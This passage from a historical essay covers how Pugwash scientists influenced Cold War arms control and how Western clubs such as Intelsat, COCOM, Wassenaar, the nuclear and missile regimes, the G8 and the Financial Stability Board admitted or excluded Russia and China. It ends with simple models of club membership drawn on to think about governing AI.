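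Official attitudes began to change around the time of the Moscow conference of 1960. People close to Western governments started to attend, among them Jerome Wiesner, who became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the government. They did not need the Soviet delegates to be independent, because if the delegates were reporting to the Kremlin, talking to them was a way to reach it.

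### Sealed stations and the test ban

Scholars often credit Pugwash with helping bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, and in this case the documents let us follow an idea almost day by day. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over a ban since 1958. Each could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water with its own instruments. Underground explosions were harder to identify because they could look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor, but Soviet officials feared the inspectors would spy.

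At Pugwash's tenth conference, held in London from 3 to 7 September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a proposal for a large network of automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". Each country would install sealed instruments on its own territory and regularly send them, with their records, to an international commission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter (FAS, 1962), the stations were meant to give the commission enough data that it would need very few inspections. American negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to international control posts.

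Three weeks after the conference, the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, discussed the proposal in a secret letter to Kennedy (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). He mentioned Pugwash by name and credited the idea to two British participants, the geophysicist Edward Bullard and William Penney, the deputy chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority. He described it as "a sort of mechanical control without men". He wrote that the Soviet Union did not think the stations necessary but would accept some near the borders of the nuclear powers and two or three on each power's own soil. He added that he had been told very prominent American scientists approved, and that since the scientists agreed, the governments could move quickly.

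Kennedy taped his discussion of the letter with his advisers on 29 September 1962 (*Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, edited by Naftali and Zelikow). He called in Wiesner without telling him who had written the letter, and asked whether Bullard and Penney were any good. Wiesner already had the scientists' statement, in which they asked only for "enough" stations, and had started a study of how many it would take. He first said hundreds, then guessed between 50 and 200, and was sure that two or three would make no difference. He thought even a large network would leave some tremors unexplained, so some compulsory inspections would still be necessary.

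Wiesner also thought that the Soviet Union could hide one or two explosions under any system, but not a long series, and that underground tests were not very valuable anyway. He said the difficulty was that the administration had "a political problem here at home". If he was right, better instruments alone would not have settled the dispute.

Kennedy's reply followed Wiesner's advice. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the Pugwash suggestions "worthy of intensive development" but asked for many more stations and a modest number of inspections. In November the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the sealed instruments might reduce the number of unidentified tremors, but that so many would be difficult to service and somebody might tamper with them. He also confirmed that Britain would still want inspections on Soviet soil,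 according to Hansard (1962), the record of parliamentary debates. Hansard also records that by 19 December the Soviet government was offering three stations on its territory, with access for international personnel.

The two sides then argued about the number of inspections. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, writes that the Soviet Union eventually accepted up to three a year, while the United States lowered its demand from between ten and twenty to seven. Cochran gives the American demand as up to five. There was also confusion in the talks about what each side had offered. In February 1963 the American negotiator Arthur Dean wrote to a colleague about a Soviet official's claim that Dean had privately accepted three stations and three inspections (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*).

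The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests everywhere except underground, so it needed neither sealed stations nor inspectors. Khrushchev had described a similar ban as a fallback in his September letter, though he also insisted then on a pause in underground testing. The Pugwash proposal therefore had little to do with the treaty's terms. It may have helped keep the negotiations going, but so did other things. Between October 1962 and August 1963, the American journalist Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive show that American officials were also worried about world opinion, pressure from allies and the spread of nuclear weapons.

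The scientists did get the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, to offer to allow monitoring equipment on Soviet territory. He may have found it easier to accept the idea from British scientists, with Soviet scientists' approval, than from American negotiators. But he set the number of devices himself, which made the scheme nearly useless for its original purpose.

Because the conferences were private, it was awkward to correct such misunderstandings in public. When Kissinger replied to a letter by Russell about the scheme in the *New York Times*, Rotblat asked the editor to let him set out the facts. According to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635*, he promised to do so "while keeping to the agreed procedure about public comments on these conferences".

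### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

The second claim concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Such a limit was hard to justify to a government that regarded shooting down incoming missiles as plainly a good thing. In conversations in 1964, American scientists argued for the limit by telling their Soviet colleagues that a determined attacker could defeat the defences and that a country would build more missiles if it saw its rival building defences.

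In 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel credited the Soviet scientists Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government of this view. Artsimovich led the Soviet research programme on nuclear fusion and joined the Continuing Committee in 1963. Millionshchikov was a leading member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The conversations continued in a Soviet–American study group on disarmament that grew out of Pugwash.

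The evidence that the scientists changed Soviet policy is weaker than the evidence that the sealed-station proposal spread. The first reference listed with von Hippel's *Physics Today* article, *Arms Control Physics*, is a footnote in a 1984 chapter by Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat. Soviet leaders could also have heard the argument in other ways. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made it directly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967. Kosygin rejected it, three years after the scientists' conversations.

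Soviet scientists could also discover the weaknesses of exotic defences on their own. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, recalled in Physics Today that Artsimovich led the opposition to a Soviet project for directed-energy weapons, which would attack with powerful beams. The work ran into insurmountable technical difficulties. Another senior physicist, Yuli Khariton, insisted on sending the government an honest critique, and it stopped the project at around the time of the treaty. Artsimovich may have learned something from the Americans in 1964, but he hardly needed their help to be sceptical of ambitious weapons.

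*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study, argues that if the unofficial talks had any effect, they were necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits on missile defences and to be enthusiastic about an agreement. It does not treat the talks as necessary for the treaty itself, because the two governments might have reached a similar result through ordinary bargaining. This is more plausible than the claim that Pugwash produced the treaty, but it still depends on what would have happened without the talks.

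### The argument over influence

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argues that Pugwash contributed to both the ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty that eliminated the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles. He explains this influence through what he calls the "paradox of state strength". In the United States, scientists were free to criticise the government but often had trouble getting its attention. In the Soviet Union, a few people at the top made the decisions, so a trusted scientist who could reach them could bring them a foreign idea directly.

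Evangelista's argument is a partial reply to sceptics who point out that Soviet delegates answered to the party, since delegates without the party's trust would have had nobody to report to. A leader could still ignore the advice of scientists he had let attend, or use it to support a decision he had already made. The sealed-station episode fits this limited view of influence, because Khrushchev took up the scientists' idea within weeks but adapted it to what he was willing to concede.

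Harsher critics regard Western arms control campaigners as unwitting tools of Soviet policy. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, answer that historians have documented many Soviet attempts to influence debates about peace but have not shown that these had much effect on Western policy. Critics who say Moscow used Pugwash to change Western policy therefore have the same trouble proving influence as Pugwash's admirers do.

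Kraft and colleagues distinguish direct influence on a government's decisions from indirect influence on the surrounding climate of opinion. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. They cite messages that heads of state sent to the conferences, and later tributes from Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, as signs that politicians took Pugwash seriously. Pugwash and Rotblat also shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Such tributes are weak evidence of influence, because politicians can praise scientists without taking their advice.

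Better evidence is hard to find. The Continuing Committee's minutes are usually brief, and its members preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, partly because they worried about spies. Many government papers on nuclear weapons remain secret. Kraft and Sachse therefore suggest paying less attention to influence in the narrow sense and treating the organisation's long survival as a sign of its usefulness. But survival does not show whom the meetings served, since a government might support them for years because it could gather intelligence or spread propaganda there. Kubbig (1998), who worked with previously neglected sources, calls the scientists "icebreakers" of the Cold War and finds that the conferences mattered as a place to communicate, though with clear limits.

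### China leaves and comes back

China was withdrawing from Pugwash while Western governments were becoming more favorable to it. Zhou Peiyuan attended four conferences between 1957 and 1960. The historian Gordon Barrett writes in *Minding the Gap* that for the next 25 years, official Chinese positions on Pugwash ranged from ambivalence to outright hostility.

Chinese officials had been in control from the beginning. When Russell and Joliot-Curie wrote to the geologist Li Siguang about the manifesto, they thought they were contacting a fellow scientist. Foreign Ministry officials held many meetings about the letters and drafted answers in Li's name, and the matter reached the office of the premier, Zhou Enlai. Li never replied to Russell's appeal. Zhou Peiyuan had more freedom and used the conferences to make new contacts, but a review of Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*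 describes men like him mainly as emissaries of the Chinese state.

The break between China and the Soviet Union explains much of the withdrawal, because relations with Moscow strongly affected how China took part. The agenda probably contributed too. In the early 1960s the American, British and Soviet scientists who dominated the committee were looking for ways to monitor a test ban. China had not yet tested a bomb, so a ban would have suited it much less than the countries that already had nuclear weapons.

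Pugwash invited Chinese scientists from the start and never expelled them or changed its rules to keep them out. But it could not give Beijing a strong reason to keep sending them, and their government could end their participation whenever it chose. Zhou and foreign colleagues such as the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin belonged to personal networks that survived the years of official disapproval, and Chinese scientists returned in the mid-1980s. By then China had also joined the IAEA, so its return to Pugwash may be due more to a general change in its foreign policy than to anything the organisers did.

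### What governments still had to do

An unofficial forum could bring in people whom governments would not officially meet. It also let scientists from both sides endorse a plan before either government had accepted it, so a leader could adopt the plan without appearing to give in to the other side. But Pugwash could not settle how many stations or inspections there should be, or overrule a government that refused. The IAEA's board, despite its quarrels, could vote to inspect a Japanese reactor over Soviet opposition and then send inspectors.

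The idea of placing foreign seismometers in the Soviet Union returned in October 1985. At a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet government was now willing to let a foreign group install them around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Cochran, who then worked for an American environmental organisation, was already promoting a joint project to monitor both countries' test sites. Scientists had again conveyed the offer, which was possible because Gorbachev, who had come to power in March and stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August, was prepared to give up secrecy that his predecessors had defended for decades.

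## 1964–2026: Western clubs that admitted, refused or expelled former adversaries

Pugwash could invite Soviet and Chinese scientists at little risk because it distributed no benefits and could not bind any government. Governments risked more in the clubs they ran themselves. From the 1940s on, the United States and its allies created bodies that controlled satellite circuits, sensitive exports and seats at the leading summits. The members eventually had to decide whether to include Moscow or Beijing.

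### Intelsat and its Soviet competitor

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat, an international organisation to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States was behind in the space race and wanted a quick success. It also wanted influence in developing countries, partly to keep them from becoming communist. American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes Intelsat as a template for an AI project.

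Members voted in proportion to their use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent as others joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required the support of members with another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed about a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

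The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. The founders expected the American technological lead to shrink and had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. It also transferred management from COMSAT, a private company the American government had created for the purpose, to Intelsat itself. The founders had agreed in 1964 that the permanent organisation would be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telephone matters. A rival that belonged to the union could therefore join without a vote by the founders.

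The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for more than twenty years. Most of its long-distance traffic was domestic, so it had little need for a global system. In 1971 it and its allies launched a competing organisation, Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote but remained small. Moscow was still willing to use Intelsat's satellites, and that same year it agreed with Washington to move their emergency hotline to satellite links, one through Intelsat and another through a Soviet system. China joined Intelsat in 1977 and the Soviet Union in 1991, the year it dissolved.

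Neither newcomer could do the United States much harm, because a member with little traffic had few votes and no veto, and the Americans had already built the kind of system they wanted. But Intelsat sold its members a service and did not ask them to give up anything dangerous. Its history is stronger evidence that rivals will eventually buy something useful from a bloc than that they will accept limits on their own conduct.

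### How COCOM became the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. It grew to 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Delegates met weekly in an annex of the American embassy in Paris. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed the consent of all the other members. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) notes that the United States was the most likely to veto a sale.

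COCOM never admitted the countries it was formed to counter. In November 1993 its members decided to close it, and they did so on 31 March 1994. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, writes that they closed it because the American government had come to think the embargo was hindering market reforms in Russia, while the allies wanted to protect their exports and felt that the United States dominated the committee. The members still wanted to coordinate export controls, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced. They began negotiating a successor aimed at dangerous sales in general.

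At a meeting in December 1994 the Americans reportedly pressed to start the arrangement without Russia, because Russia had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The Europeans thought an arrangement without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate, and refused. In June 1995 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, reached a compromise in which Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran and to sell it no equipment for reprocessing nuclear fuel. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, Russia joined the negotiations that September, along with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia.

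Russia thus became a founder, as the Soviet Union had at the IAEA, but it had only a few months to influence the text. The first full meeting, in Vienna in April 1996, broke up over when a government had to report selling something that another member had refused to sell. The other delegations wanted governments to report when they issued the licence, while Russia preferred to report after the sale. One delegate told a reporter, "We were not able to accept a sham of an organization". Russia gave way in July, and 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they had negotiated it.

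Members had much weaker obligations under the new arrangement than under COCOM. They agreed on lists of weapons and *dual-use* goods (civilian products that also have military uses) and undertook to control exports of them, but each government decided for itself whether to allow a sale. If a government licensed a sensitive item that another member had refused to sell in the previous three years, it had to tell the others within 60 days, but they could not stop the sale. Only half the members sent data on dual-use goods for the first voluntary exchange in September 1996, though many more took part the following spring.

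The allies would probably have ended up with weaker controls than COCOM's even if Russia had stayed out. The Congressional Research Service found that none of the participants seemed to want controls that strong. France and Germany, like Russia, opposed an American proposal that members give advance notice of arms sales to troubled regions. Once the Soviet threat had gone, the allies no longer agreed about whom to deny weapons.

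Russia later helped keep the arrangement weak. In 1999 Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked American proposals for fuller reporting and for a ban on selling what another member had refused to sell. In late 2000 Russia told the United States it would no longer keep its 1995 promise about arms sales to Iran. Carnegie warns that admitted rivals may go back on their concessions in this way.

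Lipson had hoped that regular contact would gradually teach officials from the former target countries to take export controls seriously. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, concludes that membership has not improved Russia's export decisions as expected, although it has given other members some insight into them. It adds that Russia has tended to treat information exchanges as a chance to gather intelligence.

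### Russia's veto since 2022

COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement both relied on unanimity. A single COCOM member could block an export to a communist country, whereas a single Wassenaar member can block only collective decisions, such as adding a new technology to the control lists. The lists have to grow as technology changes, so the consensus rule favours whichever member wants the fewest new controls.

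After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments tried to cut off Russia's supply of advanced technology while still belonging to an export control body with it. According to the law firm Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), Russia and a few other states have since vetoed additions to both of its lists. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that members still made small updates in 2025, but Russia prevented agreement on several larger proposals. Russia may also be keeping out new members. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document that accuses Russia of obstructing admissions for some time, even though Montenegro had met all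 the conditions.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling Russia or any other member, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published in 2024 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Creating one would require the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.

They have instead begun to adopt the blocked controls separately, an approach that officials call "Wassenaar minus one". Their experts still discuss quantum computers, chip-making equipment and industrial 3D printing at Wassenaar meetings, and governments then write the results into national law. France did so for quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February 2024. Britain followed in March, Canada in June, and several others by the end of the year.

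The American version, which took effect in September 2024, works through a licence exception. Exporters need a licence to send the newly listed items anywhere unless the destination has adopted equivalent controls, which the government checks item by item. At the start, Canada qualified for a whole category of quantum-related electronics and Australia for only part of it. Officials normally refuse licences for countries in the most restricted groups, which include China. By November 2024, CSIS had counted eleven countries that had introduced or announced matching controls on at least some of the items. The group has no secretariat and takes no votes. A country qualifies for the exception by changing its law, so existing partners have no formal veto over a newcomer, though the United States decides whether the new law is equivalent.

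The European Commission can legally update the EU's common list only to reflect international commitments that the member states have accepted, and Russia had prevented the Wassenaar members from accepting any such commitment together. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that on 23 May 2025 the EU states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated these commitments as a sufficient legal basis. Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius (2026), in *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026*, call this the first time the EU had put controls on its list that the international regimes had not unanimously agreed.

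Russia's veto has therefore delayed the new controls more than it has prevented them, at least among the countries most willing to adopt them. The delay still matters, partly because non-members such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel use the published Wassenaar lists as a model for their own controls. When the lists fall behind, those countries have to choose among a dozen slightly different national ones. And because goods move freely within the EU, an exporter could for a time have bought an item in a member state that controlled it and shipped it abroad from one that did not.

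The Wassenaar Arrangement's troubles also have causes other than Russia. According to a June 2026 SIPRI paper, the United States was a leading member "until recently", and in March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. The Trump administration has put effort into newer groups. In December 2025 it convened a summit to launch Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for chips and AI. Digital Policy Alert's *The United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands* records that ten more countries signed in June 2026. CSIS had warned that many European governments would be wary of a new export control regime explicitly aimed at China because of their trade with it.

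### The same applicant, two answers

Two other export control groups considered China in 2004, and only one of them let it in.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries started in 1987, restricts exports of missiles that can carry nuclear weapons and, since 1992, chemical or biological weapons. It later admitted Russia. In the early 1990s the Russian space company Glavkosmos had a contract to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them, and the United States suspected that India could use the technology for missiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that the United States offered Russia access to the commercial satellite launch market and a part in building a space station if it followed the regime's rules. In July 1993 Russia agreed, over Glavkosmos's objections, to sell India finished engines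 but not the technology to make them. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the United States would open talks on commercial space cooperation in return. Russian delegates first attended the regime's annual meeting in October 1995.

China took similar steps but was not admitted. In November 2000 it announced that it would not help other countries build ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and in August 2002 it published a list of exports that needed government approval. It applied to join the missile regime in 2004 and promised to follow its guidelines in the meantime. That autumn, shortly before the members met in Seoul, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one of them for spreading missile technology. The members did not reach the consensus needed to admit China. In Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*, an American official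 said that China did not yet meet the regime's standards for export controls and behaviour. Ten other applicants, including Romania and Slovenia, were not admitted either.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group had accepted China a few months earlier. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other nuclear exporters founded the group in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test, to agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. The Soviet Union was included from the start, despite the Cold War, because it was a main supplier and did not want more countries to have the bomb either. Lucas notes in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that China was the last of the five officially recognised nuclear-weapon states to join.

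On 4 May 2004, weeks before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China agreed to supply Pakistan with a second reactor at Chashma. The group's guidelines forbid such sales to countries that do not place all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and Pakistan does not. Henry Hyde, the chairman of the House International Relations Committee, called China one of the world's "principal sinners" in spreading weapons technology, according to the Arms Control Association. But the American government supported China's application. In the US State Department's *State Dept. Recommends Broader Nonproliferation Role for China* (2004), Assistant Secretary John Wolf argued that membership would encourage China to act more responsibly in nuclear trade. The group did not apply its rules to contracts a new member had signed before joining, so the Pakistani sale went ahead. China later supplied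 two more reactors at the same site, arguing that an older agreement covered them too.

Doubts about Chinese exports arose in both decisions, so the American position seems to explain much of the difference between them. China's importance as a nuclear supplier may also have made it harder to exclude. A government can cite a country's conduct to justify either admitting or refusing it, so a bloc's published entry criteria are a poor guide to whom it will admit.

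In 2016 India applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China has a vote. The application failed at the June meeting, where China and some other members raised what The Wire's *India to Be Admitted as MTCR Member on Monday* called "procedural issues". India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime the following week and the Wassenaar Arrangement at the end of 2017. China has no vote in either. This is close to a natural experiment on the effect of China's veto, but the veto is not the whole explanation. India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which matters more in a nuclear club than in the others, and China was not alone in objecting. Pakistan also applied to the nuclear group in 2016, and Arms Control Association's *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* notes that the members have never reached consensus on either country.

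### China outside Wassenaar

Sources disagree on whether China ever applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI writes that it applied in the 2000s and that the application stalled. But a diplomatic source in Vienna, quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), says China has never applied. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2010) supports the diplomat's account, since it mentions a formal application to the missile regime but only "contact and exchanges" with Wassenaar. A 2015 report suggested that Chinese officials saw little point in applying to Wassenaar until the missile regime had admitted China.

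Because China sold weapons to Iran and Pakistan, the founding members did not invite it to join in the 1990s. But William Reinsch, then in charge of American export controls, told a Senate hearing in 2000 that the most advanced economies in the group considered China "an important market, not a threat". Some members wanted it to join. Chinese officials held five rounds of talks with the arrangement, the last in 2008, and still attend its briefings.

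Meanwhile, China has copied some of the rules without becoming a member. Its justice ministry said in 2024 that some of the dual-use items it controls, including drones, come from the Wassenaar list. This suits both sides up to a point, because the members' exporters compete on more equal terms and China does not have to explain its sales to anybody. But China chooses which rules to copy and can add others for its own purposes. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of critical minerals, partly in retaliation for American controls on chips, and SIPRI finds that these restrictions go far beyond anything the regimes have agreed.

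China's foreign ministry complained in 2022 that certain countries were trying to turn the existing regimes into "a new COCOM". Wassenaar's members did not found it for that purpose, and they pledged in its basic document not to direct it against any state. But the newer controls that Western governments coordinate outside Wassenaar increasingly function like COCOM.

SIPRI suggests that the members could reconsider China's applications, in the hope that closer involvement would encourage it to realign its controls with theirs, but acknowledges that this would be very difficult at present. Admitting China would also give a second country the power to block the members' lists, after several years of experience with the first. But China now makes many of the technologies in question. The members consider whether buyers can get an item elsewhere when they decide whether to control it, so Chinese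 industry already influences the lists from outside.

### The G8 and the Financial Stability Board

Russia's time in the G8 is the clearest case of a club admitting a former adversary and later removing it, though it had little to do with technology. The G7 leaders let Russian president Boris Yeltsin join parts of their summits from 1994 and made Russia a full participant in 1998, when the group became the G8. Russia's economy was much smaller than the others', but President Bill Clinton wanted to support Yeltsin's reforms and make it easier for him to accept NATO enlargement. The seven finance ministers kept meeting without their Russian colleague, so Russia got the prestige of the summit without a full part in the economic work it was created to do.

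Russia first chaired the G8 in 2006. In March 2014, after it annexed Crimea, the other seven members suspended its participation and moved the summer summit from Sochi to Brussels. They needed no vote or legal procedure because the G8 had no charter and consisted mainly of meetings. Russia announced in 2017 that it was leaving permanently. Membership had not deterred Russia from taking Crimea, which its government valued far more than a seat at a yearly summit. Donald Trump has repeatedly called for Russia's return, but the other members have not agreed.

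The G7's forum for financial regulators, by contrast, later admitted China and Russia. The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, so that officials could share information about risks to the world's banks and markets. They soon added a few other financial centres, including Hong Kong, which joined ten years before the government in Beijing did. When the American and European banking systems nearly collapsed in 2008, the rich countries needed help from governments that were not in the forum, and the G20 leaders demanded that it expand. In March 2009 the forum invited the G20 countries it had left out, including China, Russia, India and Brazil. The following month the leaders renamed it the Financial Stability Board and gave it a broader mandate.

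The board's members also accepted more obligations than before, promising to apply international financial standards and to let other members review how well they did so. The board works by consensus and cannot force a government to comply, but on paper its rules became stronger as it admitted more countries, whereas export controls became weaker when Wassenaar replaced COCOM. All the board's members stood to lose from another banking crash, and none had reason to fear safer Chinese banks. The forum had also been more an exclusive club of rich countries than a bloc. Its founders had not set it up to counter China or Russia, so admitting those countries did not mean abandoning its original purpose.

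### Too few doors, most of them opened at once

The dates look like a fairly varied set of precedents.

| Body | Started | Moscow | Beijing | How members decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | 1949, closed 1994 | Never a member | Never a member | Unanimity |
| Intelsat | 1964 | Joined 1991 | Joined 1977 | Mostly votes weighted by use |
| G7 / G8 | 1975 | Full participant 1998, suspended 2014 | Never a member | Informal agreement |
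| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Founder | Joined 2004 | Consensus |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Joined 1995 | Applied 2004, not accepted | Consensus |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Founder | Outside | Consensus |
| Financial Stability Forum / Board | 1999 | Joined 2009 | Joined 2009 | Consensus |

A late entrant usually got in because it had changed its policies, because a crisis had made it indispensable, or because the club offered something it badly wanted. Often two of these reasons applied. Russia in the mid-1990s, for example, was no longer communist and wanted to launch Western satellites. A country's behaviour did not always decide whether it got in. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group despite a bad record, but was kept out of the Missile Technology Control Regime even after it had behaved well.

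The export control groups admitted members and adopted rules by consensus. Any existing member could block an applicant, and once admitted, the new member could block later applicants and new rules. Members could demand concessions only before admitting an applicant. Intelsat avoided this problem by fixing in advance who could join and by giving small users few votes, and the IAEA had avoided it through majority voting.

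These cases are less independent than they appear in the table. Russia entered the missile regime, Wassenaar and the G8 within about three years, under the same president, when it was weak and Western governments wanted his reforms to succeed. The three admissions are closer to one event than to three separate tests of whether blocs admit former adversaries. The Soviet Union's entry into Intelsat in 1991 was part of the same upheaval.

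It is also hard to judge how membership affected the newcomers. Governments tended to admit a former adversary when they already believed it was changing, so changes already under way, rather than membership, may explain its good conduct afterwards. Russia's later conduct is equally hard to interpret because nobody knows how it would have behaved if it had never joined. The sample also favours organisations that lasted long enough, or quarrelled publicly enough, for people to write about them. Blocs that never considered admitting a rival leave few records of the question.

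China's admissions in 2004 and 2009 may be more useful for thinking about AI, since China was growing stronger and had not changed its form of government. But neither the nuclear group nor the financial forum was founded as a bloc against China. COCOM was the body in the table most clearly aimed at Moscow and Beijing, and its members closed it without admitting either. None of these clubs admitted the state it was founded to counter while that state was still both powerful and hostile. These cases cannot show how likely such an admission would be, which is one reason to look at formal models of how clubs choose members.

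## 1998–2023: what research on international clubs predicts

The historical cases are few and closely connected, so researchers have also reasoned from governments' incentives. They estimate what each government would gain or lose by joining an organisation, predict which would join, and compare the prediction with simulations or membership records. Most of this research concerns trade, climate change or European security.

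### Admitting states one at a time

Most international organisations start small and grow. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that starting small can be rational for founders. If the states keenest on cooperation begin alone and let others in later, the organisation can end up with stricter rules than if everyone had joined at the start.

Suppose, for example, that seven states must agree on the strictness, or depth, of shared rules, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferred depths are 10, 9, 8, 3, 2, 1 and 1. They decide by majority, and each votes for whichever proposal is closer to its own preference. If all seven found the organisation together, they settle on the median preference, 3. The state that prefers 3 and the three below it would vote down any stricter proposal, and that same state and the three above it would vote down any laxer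 one.

If the first three states found the club alone, they settle on a depth of 9. Some years later, the fourth state's preference has risen from 3 to 7, perhaps because it has had an accident of its own, and the founders admit it. Four states have no single middle preference, so we can take the point halfway between the middle two, 9 and 8, which is 8.5. Admitting the fourth state therefore lowers the club's depth by half a point. If the last three states' preferences also rise to 7 before they join, all seven settle on 7 instead of 3.

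The founders gain by waiting for preferences to change, and admitting states in the right order is not enough. If the other four join one by one with their original preferences, and all members vote again each time, the depth falls from 9 to 8.5, 8, 5.5 and finally 3. The first two admissions do little harm, so the founders might not see the danger until the third. A consensus rule would protect the founders by letting any of them veto a relaxation of the rules, but it would also let any newcomer veto additions to them, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

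The argument offers little help with a rival whose preference never changes. If the rival still wants a depth of 1 after twenty years, there is never a right time to admit it. The founders could let it in anyway and outvote it, since 10, 9, 8 and 1 also give a median of 8.5. But a vote cannot make a great power obey rules it dislikes that much. The Soviet Union tolerated losing votes at the IAEA when the decisions placed no obligations on it.

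### When an outsider would join

A simple condition helps to separate the things that might bring an outsider in. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A state joins if

B + P ≥ C + V

where B is the benefit of membership, P the penalties it suffers by staying out, C the cost of complying with the rules, and V the value of its own alternative. With a benefit of 5, penalties of 2, a cost of 4 and an alternative worth 1, the state compares 7 with 5 and joins. If the alternative becomes worth 4, it compares 7 with 8 and stays out.

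The founders can try to change any of the four numbers, but changing one can change another. A chip embargo raises the penalty for staying out and also gives the target state a reason to build its own chip industry. If the state succeeds, the penalty might fall to 1 and the value of the alternative might rise to 3. The state would then compare 6 with 7 and stay out.

Penalties also encourage a state to join only if joining ends them. A bloc that wants to stay ahead of its rival may intend to keep its export controls whatever the rival signs. The controls would then have no effect on the rival's decision. In the first example, the rival would compare 5 with 5 and have no particular reason to join.

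The condition ignores whether existing members want the applicant to join. China promised in 2004 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime but was still not admitted.

### Climate clubs and the price of staying out

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, made a much more detailed calculation of this kind. He began with *free-riding*, which means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world. In his simplest model, a country that considers only itself sets a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy multiplied by the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Ten equal countries would each charge a tenth of the price that would be best for the group.

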